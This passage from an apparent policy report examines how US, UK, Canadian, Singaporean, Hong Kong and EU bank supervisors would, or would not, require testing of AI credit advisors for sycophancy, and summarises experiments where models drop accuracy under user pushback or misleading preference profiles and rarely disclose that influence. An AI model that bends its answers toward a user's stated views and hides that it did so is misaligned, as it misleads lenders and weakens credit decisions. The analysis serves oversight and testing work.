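The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) withdrew the booklet along with the 2011 guidance. Examiners lost a text that tied the amount of checking to what the AI was for, the principle a bank would most need to apply to a tool that writes prose. But the two documents had not given banks a working check on sycophancy. Both predate ChatGPT, neither addresses it, and a bank could always have argued that its advisor supported only a minor function.

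### Why the agencies left generative AI out

The OCC (2026) presented the new guidance as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and base examinations on risk. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave a fuller explanation ten days later in a speech, published on 1 May as the Federal Reserve's *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026). She argued that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and applied it "in unintended ways". She said new technologies might need a different approach, and meanwhile she expected "other risk-management and governance practices" to support banks that adopt generative AI. She also wanted supervisors to focus on the problems that cause banks to fail.

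Bowman asked which aspects of model risk management should apply to AI, and left the question open. She also said that for any use of AI, supervisors need to know whether the bank uses it for material tasks, whether many employees have access to it, and whether it directly affects customers, "as with credit determinations". An advisor that most of a bank's lenders use to write credit memos deserves attention under these criteria, because it meets the first two and comes close to meeting the third.

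Critics of the exclusion mostly accept that old methods fit new tools badly, but they object that nothing replaced the old guidance. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* calls the agencies' text "silent on what replaces the expectation" and predicts that examiners will keep asking banks "What is your effective challenge?" It notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the 2011 guidance was a rule despite its label, and it suggests that the new exclusion may work the same way. It also argues that Enron's risk committee and WorldCom's internal auditors were controls on paper that were not designed to challenge anyone.

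Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have to face the risks of a technology their regulators chose not to discuss. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, was more optimistic in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*. Harker thought that examiners already had tools to check that AI systems operate safely.

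The OCC and the Federal Reserve now seem to raise AI in every routine examination, according to a Reuters report based on three people with knowledge of the matter and relayed by Tolomia (2026). Examiners press banks about its use in higher-risk functions such as lending, customer verification and sanctions screening of payments. So far the agencies have used these conversations mainly to gather facts and have not required particular practices.

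This supports the critics' prediction, but it also shows the weakness of relying on a general duty. A bank can answer a fact-finding question truthfully by describing a policy, a training course and a human reviewer, without having tested any of the tool's answers. Bowman had a reasonable case against carrying over all the old methods, because a default model's forecasts can be compared with actual defaults, while a credit memo has no single outcome to check it against. But effective challenge is the part of the old system that transfers most easily, since it requires only a capable and independent person who can get the tool changed. The agencies could have kept that principle for generative AI and left the methods open, as the 2021 booklet had nearly done.

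The agencies also promised a request for information on AI, a public notice in which they put questions to banks, suppliers and researchers before deciding what to write. It is unclear whether they have issued it or what questions it would contain. The request that Greenfield described to Congress is no substitute, because it dates from 2021, when hardly any bank staff consulted language models. In May the OCC appeared to be preparing guidance for banks, according to the reading of its half-yearly risk report in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). But the dangers Goodwin reported from the document were fraud and cyberattacks, and Bowman's speech also dwelt on cyberattacks. A request written with those concerns in mind could easily leave out the quality of the advice that bank staff receive.

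### The OCC's framework for examiners

In November the OCC published a framework for its own examiners. It uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following an executive order of September 2026. The OCC explains in a footnote that the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, because the April guidance already covers other AI. The agencies had excluded generative and agentic AI from that guidance.

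The OCC's framework places no duty on banks. The OCC does not expect banks to assess their own use of AI against the framework and says it sets no enforceable standard, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. But the law firm Morrison Foerster tells its clients in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework shows what examiners may consider, so banks that want a smooth examination will probably study it. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC did not issue the framework, so it guides examinations only at banks that the OCC supervises.

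The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under six pillars. Two components, on human review and on cybersecurity, each appear under two pillars. The last column of the table below applies each pillar to an AI advisor and is not the OCC's wording.

| Pillar | Components | A question an examiner could ask about sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May lenders ask the advisor to confirm a view they already hold? |
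| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | How many loan decisions rest on its drafts? |
| Control | Human review; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Does anyone other than the person who asked review the answer? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human review; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who would notice if the advisor became more agreeable? |
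| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Can the bank suspend the advisor after a bad update and carry on lending? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Do testers ever tell the advisor what they think? |

Examiners would have to think of such questions themselves. Neither sycophancy nor over-reliance on AI appears in the framework's executive summary, its component titles, or Morrison Foerster's account of the components on human review, model risk management and performance monitoring. The OCC intends to update the framework regularly, so it could add an example on sycophancy without a formal rulemaking.

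#### Ranking by consequence

How closely an examiner looks at a tool depends on the tool's materiality. The OCC suggests that a bank may classify its uses of AI by their potential consequences, how much agency it gives the machine, and the degree of human oversight. The bank need not consider how technically sophisticated the system is. As a general principle, this is better than the April footnote, which excludes a tool because of its technology alone.

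The criteria conflict when applied to an AI advisor. The advisor makes no decisions, so the bank has given it little agency, and a person reads everything it writes. Both facts suggest a low ranking, and the OCC's example places "internal drafting assistance" on the safer side. But a bad credit memo can have large consequences. Morrison Foerster's list of relevant factors also includes financial impact and whether a decision can be reversed, and a bank cannot easily take back a five-year loan. A bank could defend either a low or a high ranking from this text, and it has an incentive to choose the low one because that brings less testing.

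Human oversight is a particularly poor guide when the fault is sycophancy. A person who works closely with an AI system is more likely to catch most faults, but sycophancy is a response to that person's own views. A lender who comments on six of the advisor's drafts has exercised a good deal of oversight, but she has also told the advisor six times what she hopes to read.

#### Human review, model risk management and testing

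The framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can step in. Morrison Foerster reports that the level of human involvement may depend on consequences, autonomy, reversibility and operating volume. A lender who reads the advisor's draft and signs it would ordinarily count as a human in the loop, but her own opinion may have tilted the draft. Approval by a credit officer who has not seen her conversation with the advisor would be a better control, though only if the officer forms a view of the loan before asking the advisor about it.

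On model risk management, the OCC restores part of what the agencies removed in April. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC says certain principles "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring generative AI, but a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work. The reasons for adapting it include how fast a system changes, how much its answers to the same question vary, and whether it relies on models that a supplier updates continuously. These are good reasons to test more often, since a supplier's update can make last month's results obsolete. They are weaker reasons to relax independence, because frequent changes to the advisor don't make a colleague of its owner more objective.

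The component on performance monitoring comes closest to addressing sycophancy. It suggests that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. An average can easily obscure sycophancy. If lenders state a mistaken view in one conversation in twenty and the advisor gives way in half of those, its overall accuracy falls by only 2.5 percentage points, which a bank that tracks the overall figure may attribute to chance. An examiner who asked for results on the cases where the user was wrong would see a 50% failure rate. The OCC's wording gives her a basis for asking, but she would need to know to ask about those cases.

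The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may also depend on materiality, so a bank that has ranked its advisor low can cite the framework to justify doing little testing. A ranking that is too low then goes uncorrected, because the bank will not run the tests that could reveal the mistake.

The framework's fifteenth component, "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge", has the heading closest to effective challenge. The OCC places it under Assurance, a pillar meant to provide evidence that "controls continue to operate effectively". A bank can provide that evidence by showing that lenders approved every draft, without anyone checking whether the drafts would have differed if the lenders hadn't shared their opinions. However, the OCC suggests elsewhere that uses with higher consequences may warrant "more independent validation", which gives an examiner who considers the advisor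 important some support for requesting it.

### State examiners and suppliers

Most US banks hold a state charter and answer to both a state and a federal agency. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that state agencies supervise about 79% of the country's banks. The state agencies' umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, had just published a playbook of questions examiners may ask about AI, documents they may request and tiers they may apply to uses of AI.

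The playbook matters chiefly for small banks, which make up most of that 79% and which the April guidance generally leaves out. A bank with $800 million in assets may now face more organised questions about its AI from its state examiner than it would have expected from the federal model guidance. How closely the examiner looks at a drafting assistant will depend largely on the tier it is placed in. If state examiners share the federal view that drafting is one of the safer uses, they will spend their time on fraud detection and automated lending instead.

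Guidance on suppliers applies more directly to an AI advisor. Most banks get their advisors from outside suppliers, and the 2023 guidance on third-party relationships from three federal agencies covers all business arrangements, whatever the technology. Under it, banks should investigate a supplier before signing, negotiate suitable contract terms and monitor the supplier afterwards, with more effort where the risk is greater. A bank could use that process to request the supplier's own sycophancy results and to require notice before an update. Such notice would have been useful before the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

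Supplier guidance, however, concerns the relationship more than the product. The April 2026 guidance has a section on suppliers that sets stricter expectations for the product. The agencies recognise that a supplier may withhold its code, data and methods, but they still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, validate it, and keep checking its results. Those expectations would suit a rented AI advisor well, since the bank can test the advisor's answers without seeing its code. But they apply only to models, and the footnote excludes generative AI.

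The supplier guidance is also about to change. In her speech, Bowman called it "vague in its scope and application" and announced that the Federal Reserve was working with the other agencies to update and simplify it. The simpler version could still include an expectation that banks test the systems they rent. If it does not, the federal guidance that now applies most clearly to a rented advisor will be less helpful. Either way, a bank that runs an open model on its own computers has fewer expectations to meet under this guidance, because it has no supplier to monitor.

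### Three jobs for one assistant

How far these texts reach depends on what the advisor does. Suppose a lender is considering a loan to a trucking company.

**Estimating the chance of default.** She asks the advisor how likely the company is to default. In many banks the advisor would pass the company's figures to a conventional default model and report the result. The April guidance covers that default model, and validators will have tested it. The advisor can still distort the result through its choice of inputs. If the lender remarks that last year's loss was a one-off and the advisor leaves it out, the default model may return 2% instead of 5% while working as designed. The agencies warn that a sound model can carry high risk when people misapply it, so an examiner can challenge how the bank uses the default model, including how the advisor chooses its inputs.

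The advisor might instead produce the 2% itself from the accounts. This figure is a quantitative estimate from a complex statistical system, so it fits the definition, but the footnote excludes it because a generative system wrote it. A bank could also adapt a language model to return only a score. The guidance does not define "generative", so the bank would have a good argument that such a tool is ordinary AI and in scope. But a tool that reads only the accounts, and never the lender's opinion, would have little opportunity to be sycophantic, so the guidance is most likely to cover the version that least needs this kind of challenge.

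A credit memo drafted by a generative system falls outside the April guidance both because it is prose and because a generative system wrote it. If the memo quotes a figure from the default model, the guidance covers the figure but not the argument around it. A lender's optimism is most likely to appear in that argument, for example in a sentence that calls falling revenue temporary.

Examiners can also check the memo in an older way, by reading samples of loan files. Binding safety standards require banks to have sound underwriting and adequate loan documentation, so examiners can criticise a memo that ignores weak cash flow, no matter who or what drafted it. This catches individual bad memos but is unlikely to expose the cause, because a memo that an advisor slanted toward the lender's view looks the same as one that an optimistic lender wrote herself. The bank would then send the lender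 for training and leave the advisor unchanged.

**Answering policy questions.** The lender next asks whether the loan needs approval from the full credit committee, adding that she assumes it does not. The bank's rulebook usually has a definite answer. The question involves no estimate, and most banks would put a policy lookup tool in their lowest risk tier.

Some policies restate the law, though. If the lender assumes that a limit on lending to a single borrower does not apply, and the advisor wrongly agrees, the bank may break the law by signing the loan. Morrison Foerster notes that AI does not change a bank's underlying legal obligations, and the agencies expressly kept their power to act on violations of law. An examiner who finds the breach need not show that the advisor was a model or that the loan lost money. The most modest of the three jobs can therefore give supervisors their strongest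 basis for acting, but only after the advisor has given the wrong answer and somebody has acted on it.

One assistant may do all three jobs in a single conversation. Supervisors ask banks to classify uses of AI rather than products. That works for a fraud detector with one task, but not for a chat assistant when the lender decides the task as she types. The bank can write separate rules for each job and rely on lenders to notice when they move from one to another, or it can hold the whole advisor to the standard for its most consequential use. The second option would cost more, and the federal texts do not clearly require it.

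## Whether standards outside the United States reach further

Supervisors in the UK, Canada and Singapore have written standards broad enough to cover an AI advisor that answers in prose. But the Canadian and Singaporean standards do not take effect until 2027, and no regime discussed here appears to explicitly require a test for sycophancy.

### British and Canadian definitions of a model

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its model risk principles (SS1/23) in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. Its definition of a model closely follows the 2011 American one, except that the output may be "quantitative or qualitative". A language model is a statistical method, and a paragraph on why a borrower's margins fell is a qualitative output, so an AI advisor probably counts as a model. The PRA does not name generative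 AI, and a bank could argue that a chat assistant is ordinary office software, but that is hard to defend once the assistant's text goes into credit memos.

The PRA also adopted the American idea of effective challenge. It expects validators to provide "ongoing, independent, and effective challenge" to how a bank develops and uses a model, and whoever approves the model to make sure the bank acts on the validators' recommendations. The tests it lists include sensitivity testing, in which validators change an input, normally something like interest rates or a borrower's income, and see how far the output moves. For an AI advisor, the user's stated opinion is also an input, so a thoughtful validator would vary that too. Of all these texts, SS1/23 comes closest to implicitly requiring a sycophancy test, but a validator who changed only the borrower's sales figures could still claim to have done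 sensitivity testing.

SS1/23 applies only to firms incorporated in the UK that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. That leaves out most small banks and the London branches of foreign ones. It sets expectations rather than binding rules, and the PRA expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board considered overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop. This emphasis makes sense for sycophancy because the human in the loop is often the person whose opinion biased the answer, but the accountable manager will not know about the bias either unless somebody measures it.

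Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), had to change its definition of a model to cover prose. The old version of its model risk guideline, E-23, covered only models that generate quantitative estimates, according to Deeth Williams Wall's *New guidance for AI models*. The September 2025 version applies to any model that "processes input data to generate results". Torkin Manes' *OSFI’s New Guideline for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Management* notes that the definition names AI among the techniques a model may use. A model must also present its results in a format useful to business lines (Deeth Williams Wall, 2026), and a draft credit memo does that. Seven months later, the US agencies kept their own limit to quantitative estimates and also excluded generative AI.

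OSFI's *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers insurers and the branches of foreign banks as well as Canadian banks. Canadian institutions complained that its definition of a model was too broad, and OSFI replied that it had left the definition "intentionally broad". The guideline applies whether an institution built a model or obtained it from a third party, according to Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23 for AI governance* (2025), so a rented AI advisor is still in scope. OSFI expects people independent of a model's developers to review it, in more depth where the risk is higher. A bank may leave a model off its inventory if the inherent risk is negligible, but that would be hard to argue for a tool that hundreds of credit analysts consult.

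OSFI's description of model risk also suits sycophancy better than the American split between errors and misuse. It covers harm arising from a model's "design, development, deployment, and/or use", so nobody has to decide whether sycophancy is an error or a misuse. The guideline separately defines residual risk as what remains after the bank has applied its controls. A bank that has never measured its advisor's sycophancy has no basis for estimating its residual risk.

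E-23 is guidance rather than law, but OSFI can respond to weaknesses by supervising a bank more closely.

### Singapore and Hong Kong

Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reported that the guidelines of 7 October 2026 from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that this includes generative AI. The guidelines therefore cover an AI advisor whether or not it counts as a model, and whatever form its answers take.

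Institutions have until October 2027 to meet MAS's expectations on oversight and risk management systems, which include identifying their uses of AI, listing them and ranking them by materiality. They have until October 2028 to meet its expectations on controls over the AI life cycle, including testing. A bank that works to these deadlines could list its advisor a year before testing it. Failure to follow MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS may consider it when assessing an institution's risk.

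Who does the testing will depend largely on the ranking. MAS's draft guidelines propose evaluation and testing in proportion to materiality, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. An earlier MAS review of banks' practices, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), has separate sections on validation, generative AI and third-party AI. Mondaq's *Managing artificial intelligence* reports that MAS presented independent validation or review before deployment as good practice for higher-risk AI. A Singaporean bank that ranks its drafting assistant low, as American banks have an incentive to do, could reasonably settle for a check by a colleague of the developers.

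The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is firmer about suppliers. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reported that a bank remains accountable for AI that a third party develops or runs. The bank therefore cannot treat sycophancy as purely the vendor's problem.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) issued guidance on generative artificial intelligence in August 2024 to protect consumers. The HKMA expects banks to keep a human in the loop while the technology is new, but the guidance concerns customer-facing applications, such as a chatbot for depositors, so it has little bearing on an advisor for credit analysts. The HKMA's 2019 guidance, a set of general principles on AI, fits better, although it predates ChatGPT. It calls for rigorous validation before a bank uses an AI system and recommends involving an independent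 party, such as the bank's risk function or an outside consultant.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, and breaching most of its duties on high-risk systems can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. An AI advisor clearly meets the Act's definition of an AI system, which is a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". But the demanding duties apply only to systems on the Act's high-risk list. The lending use on that list is evaluating individuals' creditworthiness or setting their credit scores.

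An advisor may therefore be high-risk when an analyst uses it to judge whether a family can afford a mortgage, but not when she uses it to assess a €50 million loan to a manufacturer, because the borrower is a company. This division makes sense for a law meant to protect individuals' rights, but it leaves out the loans that could do a bank the most damage.

Article 14 of the Act does name automation bias for high-risk systems. It requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, particularly when it gives recommendations for humans to act on. *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (Sanganeria, 2026) reports that MAS similarly proposed in its draft that human oversight should account for automation bias and decision fatigue, the decline in judgement after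 many decisions.

These warnings concern a person who trusts the machine over her own judgement. A sycophantic advisor repeats her own judgement, so she may not feel that she is relying on the advisor. The warnings could even do harm if she responds by scrutinising only the answers that contradict her, since in those the advisor has not deferred to her. A bank could avoid this by training analysts to be suspicious of agreement too, but Article 14 does not mention such training.

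The Act is also weak on independence. The provider of a credit-scoring system, normally the vendor, may assess the system's compliance without an outside body. British validators must be independent, although the text they work under has less legal force. A bank that uses a general-purpose assistant for a high-risk purpose can become the provider and have to test, document and register the system. Its lawyers may prefer to forbid analysts from using the advisor on consumer loans. That would largely solve the legal problem but leave the advice on company loans untested.

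The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. That same month the European Banking Authority, which writes common guidance for the EU's bank supervisors, compared the Act with existing banking law. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. Its 2020 guidelines on lending do cover loans to companies, and they expect banks to understand the data, assumptions and limits of automated models that assess borrowers. It is debatable whether an assistant that drafts an analyst's argument is such a model.

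### The Financial Stability Board's consultation

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions but cannot bind any of them. In June 2026 it consulted on twelve sound practices for adopting AI, which it describes as a "menu" (FSB, 2026). It said in the accompanying announcement that the practices are not meant to create an international standard. Michelle Bowman, who defended the American exclusion of generative AI, chairs the committee responsible for the practices, and a deputy managing director of MAS led the detailed work. In *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, Lai (2026) reported the release of the final version, which still has twelve practices, on 16 October.

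The FSB consultation called for "appropriate and effective human oversight" suited to a use's materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability, according to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*. A separate practice on performance says banks should assess, test and monitor each use in proportion to its materiality and risk, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). As worded in these sources, neither practice calls for the tester to be independent of the tool's owner or to have the authority to get the tool changed, so a bank could follow both and still have no effective challenge.

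Some respondents thought the FSB had paid too little attention to risks. RGP's *Response to Consultation* found the discussion of risks "far thinner" than that of benefits, with detailed case studies for the benefits but only general bullet points for most of the risks. A bank that reads a general warning about unreliable output has to work out for itself that sycophancy, where the user's opinion sways the output, can be a cause. MSP Advisory's *Response to Consultation* said the report had overlooked "correlated control failure". The FSB had recognised that banks relying on the same models may trade alike, but not that their risk controls may also fail alike. If many banks rent the same advisor, its tendency to agree with users could weaken credit review at all of them at once, even if their analysts hold different opinions.

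The practices may still have some influence. Skadden expects them to shape how supervisors treat multinational institutions and advises such institutions to compare their governance with the list (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026).

### One advisor in several countries

Suppose a New York bank rents one AI advisor to help all its credit analysts assess loans to companies. Some of the analysts work at a London subsidiary that falls under SS1/23, a Frankfurt subsidiary, and branches in Toronto, Singapore and Hong Kong. In New York, the April 2026 guidance excludes the advisor.

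| Office | Must the bank list the advisor? | Must somebody independent check it? | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | Yes, in the model inventory | Yes, the validators | May 2024 |
| Toronto | Yes, unless its risk is negligible | Yes, in more depth if the risk is higher | May 2027 |
| Singapore | Yes, as a use of AI | Probably, if the bank ranks it as higher-risk | October 2027 for listing, October 2028 for testing |
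| Hong Kong | Not clearly | Recommended | November 2019 |
| Frankfurt | Yes, as a supplier contract | Not under the AI Act | January 2025 for listing |

The Frankfurt entry comes from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires banks to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. The register records who supplies the advisor and what would happen if the service failed, but it does not cover the quality of the advisor's answers.

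The case for requiring effective challenge is now strongest in London. The PRA lets a subsidiary rely on its parent's validation if the parent has managed the model's risks well and the results are relevant to the British business. But the parent may have no validation to share, because no American text clearly called for one. The London validators would then have to test the advisor themselves. If they found that it rated borrowers more favourably when analysts said they liked the deal, the New York office could use the finding because it has the same product, though different standing instructions or documents in each office could change how strongly the advisor favours the analysts' views.

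These texts therefore require a sycophancy test implicitly at most. In the UK, the requirement could follow from sensitivity testing, and in Canada from the need to understand residual risk. In Singapore, it would rest on proportionate testing and on human oversight that allows for automation bias. The Hong Kong principles call for validation of an AI system but do not mention that the user's opinion could affect it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act would come closest, but it does not apply to these loans.

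### Detection or more documentation

Supporters of wide scope can point out that validators rarely look at tools outside the inventory, and that with a broad definition the bank doesn't have to argue about whether a paragraph is an estimate. EthicAI's *Response to Consultation* also argues for involving outsiders, because independent assessors see the gap between what organisations attest to and what they do. EthicAI sells such assessments, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

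Financial firms worry more about cost. ASIFMA, a trade association for financial firms in Asia, told MAS that its draft risked "parallel, duplicative processes", especially where AI is embedded in services that are not themselves AI. ASIFMA (2026) wanted oversight to depend on context, use and impact instead. Its global counterpart, GFMA (2026), welcomed the FSB's practices but wanted them to remain principles rather than prescriptions. The concern about duplication is reasonable, even though the industry has an interest in lighter rules. A validation team with 10,000 hours a year for 200 models has an average of 50 hours for each. Adding 300 uses of AI without hiring anyone cuts that to 20 hours, and a rushed validator is likely to fall back on a standard template.

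ASIFMA's principle does not obviously support less checking of an AI advisor that influences most of a bank's credit memos. The industry has a stronger argument against having to list every spell checker and search box, and a supervisor can address it by letting banks keep only brief records of trivial tools.

A standard that covers more advisors can improve detection only as far as the validators' tests allow. Suppose one validation in ten includes a prompt stating the user's opinion, and such a prompt always reveals sycophancy. If banks validate half their advisors, they will detect 5% of the sycophantic ones. If they validate all of them, they will detect 10%, and the other 90% will get a validation report that misses the problem. The same reasoning applies to human review. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (2026), a reader's letter, argues that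 a human in the loop is not a sufficient control.

On balance, wider scope is worthwhile for advisors that influence large decisions, mainly because it gives a named person the job and the authority to examine them. Canada should provide some of the first direct evidence. From May 2027, the same advisor will count as a model in Toronto but not in New York, unless the American agencies change their guidance. A bank with analysts in both cities will be able to compare what each office finds.

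## What experiments have measured in financial tasks

Researchers can measure sycophancy in financial work when a question has a known answer, and the results vary widely. Some models lose no accuracy when a user tells them they are wrong, while others lose more than half when given a profile of a user whose preferences point to a wrong answer. For judgements with no known answer, such as how much a company should set aside for bad debts, researchers have measured only how far models shift their answers and toward whom.

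### Three kinds of pressure

Zhao and colleagues tested eight models on two sets of financial questions. In FinanceBench, the model receives the relevant company filings and must find a figure or reach a conclusion, such as how many days Amazon took to pay its suppliers in 2017. Finance Agent is harder because the model must first find the evidence with software tools.

The researchers applied three kinds of pressure. In the first, the user said the answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asked the model to try again. In the second, the user also proposed a wrong alternative. In the third, another language model wrote a description of the user's habits and opinions, designed to steer the tested model away from the right answer. The tested model received this description either in the prompt or through a memory tool, which stores an assistant's notes about its users. The table gives the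 percentage of right answers on FinanceBench.

| Model | Neutral prompt | User says "wrong" | User offers wrong alternative | Preferences in prompt | Preferences through memory tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 91 | 87 | 49 | 79 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 83 | 83 | 84 | 47 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89 | 83 | 69 | 55 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 72 | 45 | 45 or 62 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 71 | 71 | 24 | 39 |
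| GLM-4.7 | 81 | 73 | 70 | 27 | 45 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 79 | 74 | 76 | 27 | 35 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 79 | 72 | 66 | 32 | 33 |

Preferences in the prompt lowered accuracy the most for nearly every model. They cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 87% to 49%, though it had resisted both kinds of pushback, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 24%. Average accuracy stayed at about 83% when the prompt included a harmless profile, such as one saying that the user reads reports in dark mode and likes two decimal places. The loss therefore came from the content of the preferences, not the mere presence of a profile.

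Delivery through the memory tool helped some models a lot and others hardly at all. GPT-5.2 recovered to 79%, while DeepSeek 3.2 stayed at 33%. A bank can't assume that moving a lender's profile from the prompt to a memory store will make it safe.

Zhao and colleagues describe the drops from pushback as "low to modest". That fits the two OpenAI models but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lost almost half its accuracy when the user proposed a wrong alternative. The description fits Finance Agent even less well. There, a wrong alternative lowered Kimi K2 Thinking's accuracy from 50% to 22% and the average of all eight models from about 52% to 37%. Preferences in the prompt lowered the average to 32%, so the two pressures had nearly equal effects on this harder task. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception. On Finance Agent, it lost nothing from preferences in the prompt but fell from 65% to 44% when the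 user proposed a wrong alternative.

### Whether the answer discloses the influence

Zhao and colleagues used another language model to count how often each model's answers included a statement that the user's preferences had influenced them. They call this the acknowledgement rate. On FinanceBench, with preferences in the prompt, it ranged from 23% for Kimi K2 Thinking to 49% for Claude Opus 4.5. They also counted wrong answers without an acknowledgement, which made up 76% of GPT-5.2's errors.

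Disclosure was even rarer when the preferences came through the memory tool on Finance Agent. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged them in 2% of answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. The memory tool setup roughly matches how a bank's advisor would work, looking up both the accounts and the lender's profile before it writes.

These disclosure rates are hard to interpret on their own. A model that ignores the preferences has nothing to disclose, so a low rate can accompany good behaviour. On Finance Agent, the models got a third or more of the answers wrong even without pressure, so many of the undisclosed errors may have been unrelated to the user. Still, the figures give a bank little reason to rely on disclosure as a control.

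### Filtering the input

Even a bank that rents its advisor can change the advisor's input. Zhao and colleagues tested a filter, a second language model that removes biased preferences before they reach the main model. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on FinanceBench from 49% to 67% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 24% to 61%. Across the eight models, it recovered somewhat more than half of the lost accuracy. They attribute the shortfall to the filter's limits and to the preferences being technical, which can make them hard to tell from ordinary instructions.

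The distinction would be even harder to make in a bank. A good filter would delete a lender's remark that falling sales are "a temporary dip" but keep her report that the borrower has signed a new customer, even when both come in one sentence. The experiment measured how much accuracy the filter restored when the preferences were misleading, but not how much useful information it would delete when the user was right.

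Reliability labels worked better for some models. When the researchers marked the preferences as 5% reliable and the company documents as 95% reliable, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 55% to 83%, close to its neutral score. GPT-5-Nano did not improve. The researchers knew which information was misleading, but a bank that labelled everything its lenders wrote as 5% reliable would also discount what they know about their borrowers. Training a small open model on misleading examples helped least, raising its accuracy from 36% to 38%.

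### How far to trust these figures

The preferences were close to a worst case. The model that wrote them had the right answer and was instructed to write whatever was most likely to mislead the other model. Real lenders don't write their profiles that way. The fall from 87% to 49% shows how much a badly misleading profile can affect GPT-5.2, but it doesn't measure the effect of an ordinary one.

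Some of the preferences may have been reasonable to follow. In the Amazon question, the profile says that the user's team calculates payment days from year-end payables, while the reference answer uses another method. An analyst on that team would probably use the team's method and say so. Marking this as an error treats following a house definition as sycophancy. Another sample is much closer to real pressure, because it describes a senior analyst who has "flagged and escalated" AI assistants for reporting growth above 18% and who can approve or reject the bank's AI tools. Zhao and colleagues report one score for all the preferences, so readers can't tell how much of the loss came from each type.

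The comparison between pushback and preferences has a similar weakness. The pushback was short, whereas the preferences often came with a method, a history and a claim to expertise. The preferences may have had a greater effect because they were better argued, rather than because models are especially susceptible to personal profiles.

The paper also contains inconsistencies. One table gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 62% with preferences in the prompt, and two others give 45%. "Rebuttal" means a bare refutation in one section and a refutation with an alternative in another. The researchers report setting the models' randomness to zero, but also report using each model's default. They work for Writer, which sells AI systems to businesses and so has some interest in showing that such systems need protective layers. These problems don't undermine the main finding, because misleading preferences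 lowered the FinanceBench scores of all eight models, mostly by a wide margin. But they make the ranking of individual models unreliable, and developers have since replaced most of those models.

### Changes toward and away from the truth

GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 87% to 91% after a user called its answers wrong, because the objection gave the model a chance to correct the 13% that were wrong. Per 100 answers, the net gain of four points could consist of four corrections and no new mistakes, or of eight corrections and four harmful flips, in which the user's view turned a right answer into a wrong one. A bank would care about the difference, but Zhao and colleagues report only the net figure.

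In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked three models questions about mathematics and medicine, then objected to the answers with increasing force, from a plain contradiction to an invented citation. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases, from wrong to right in 44% of all cases and from right to wrong in 15%. The headline figure counts all these changes as sycophancy, but about three-quarters of them corrected a mistake. The changes from right to wrong were concentrated in medical advice rather than algebra, which is a bad sign for credit work, because a credit judgement is more like a diagnosis than an equation. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are long out of date.

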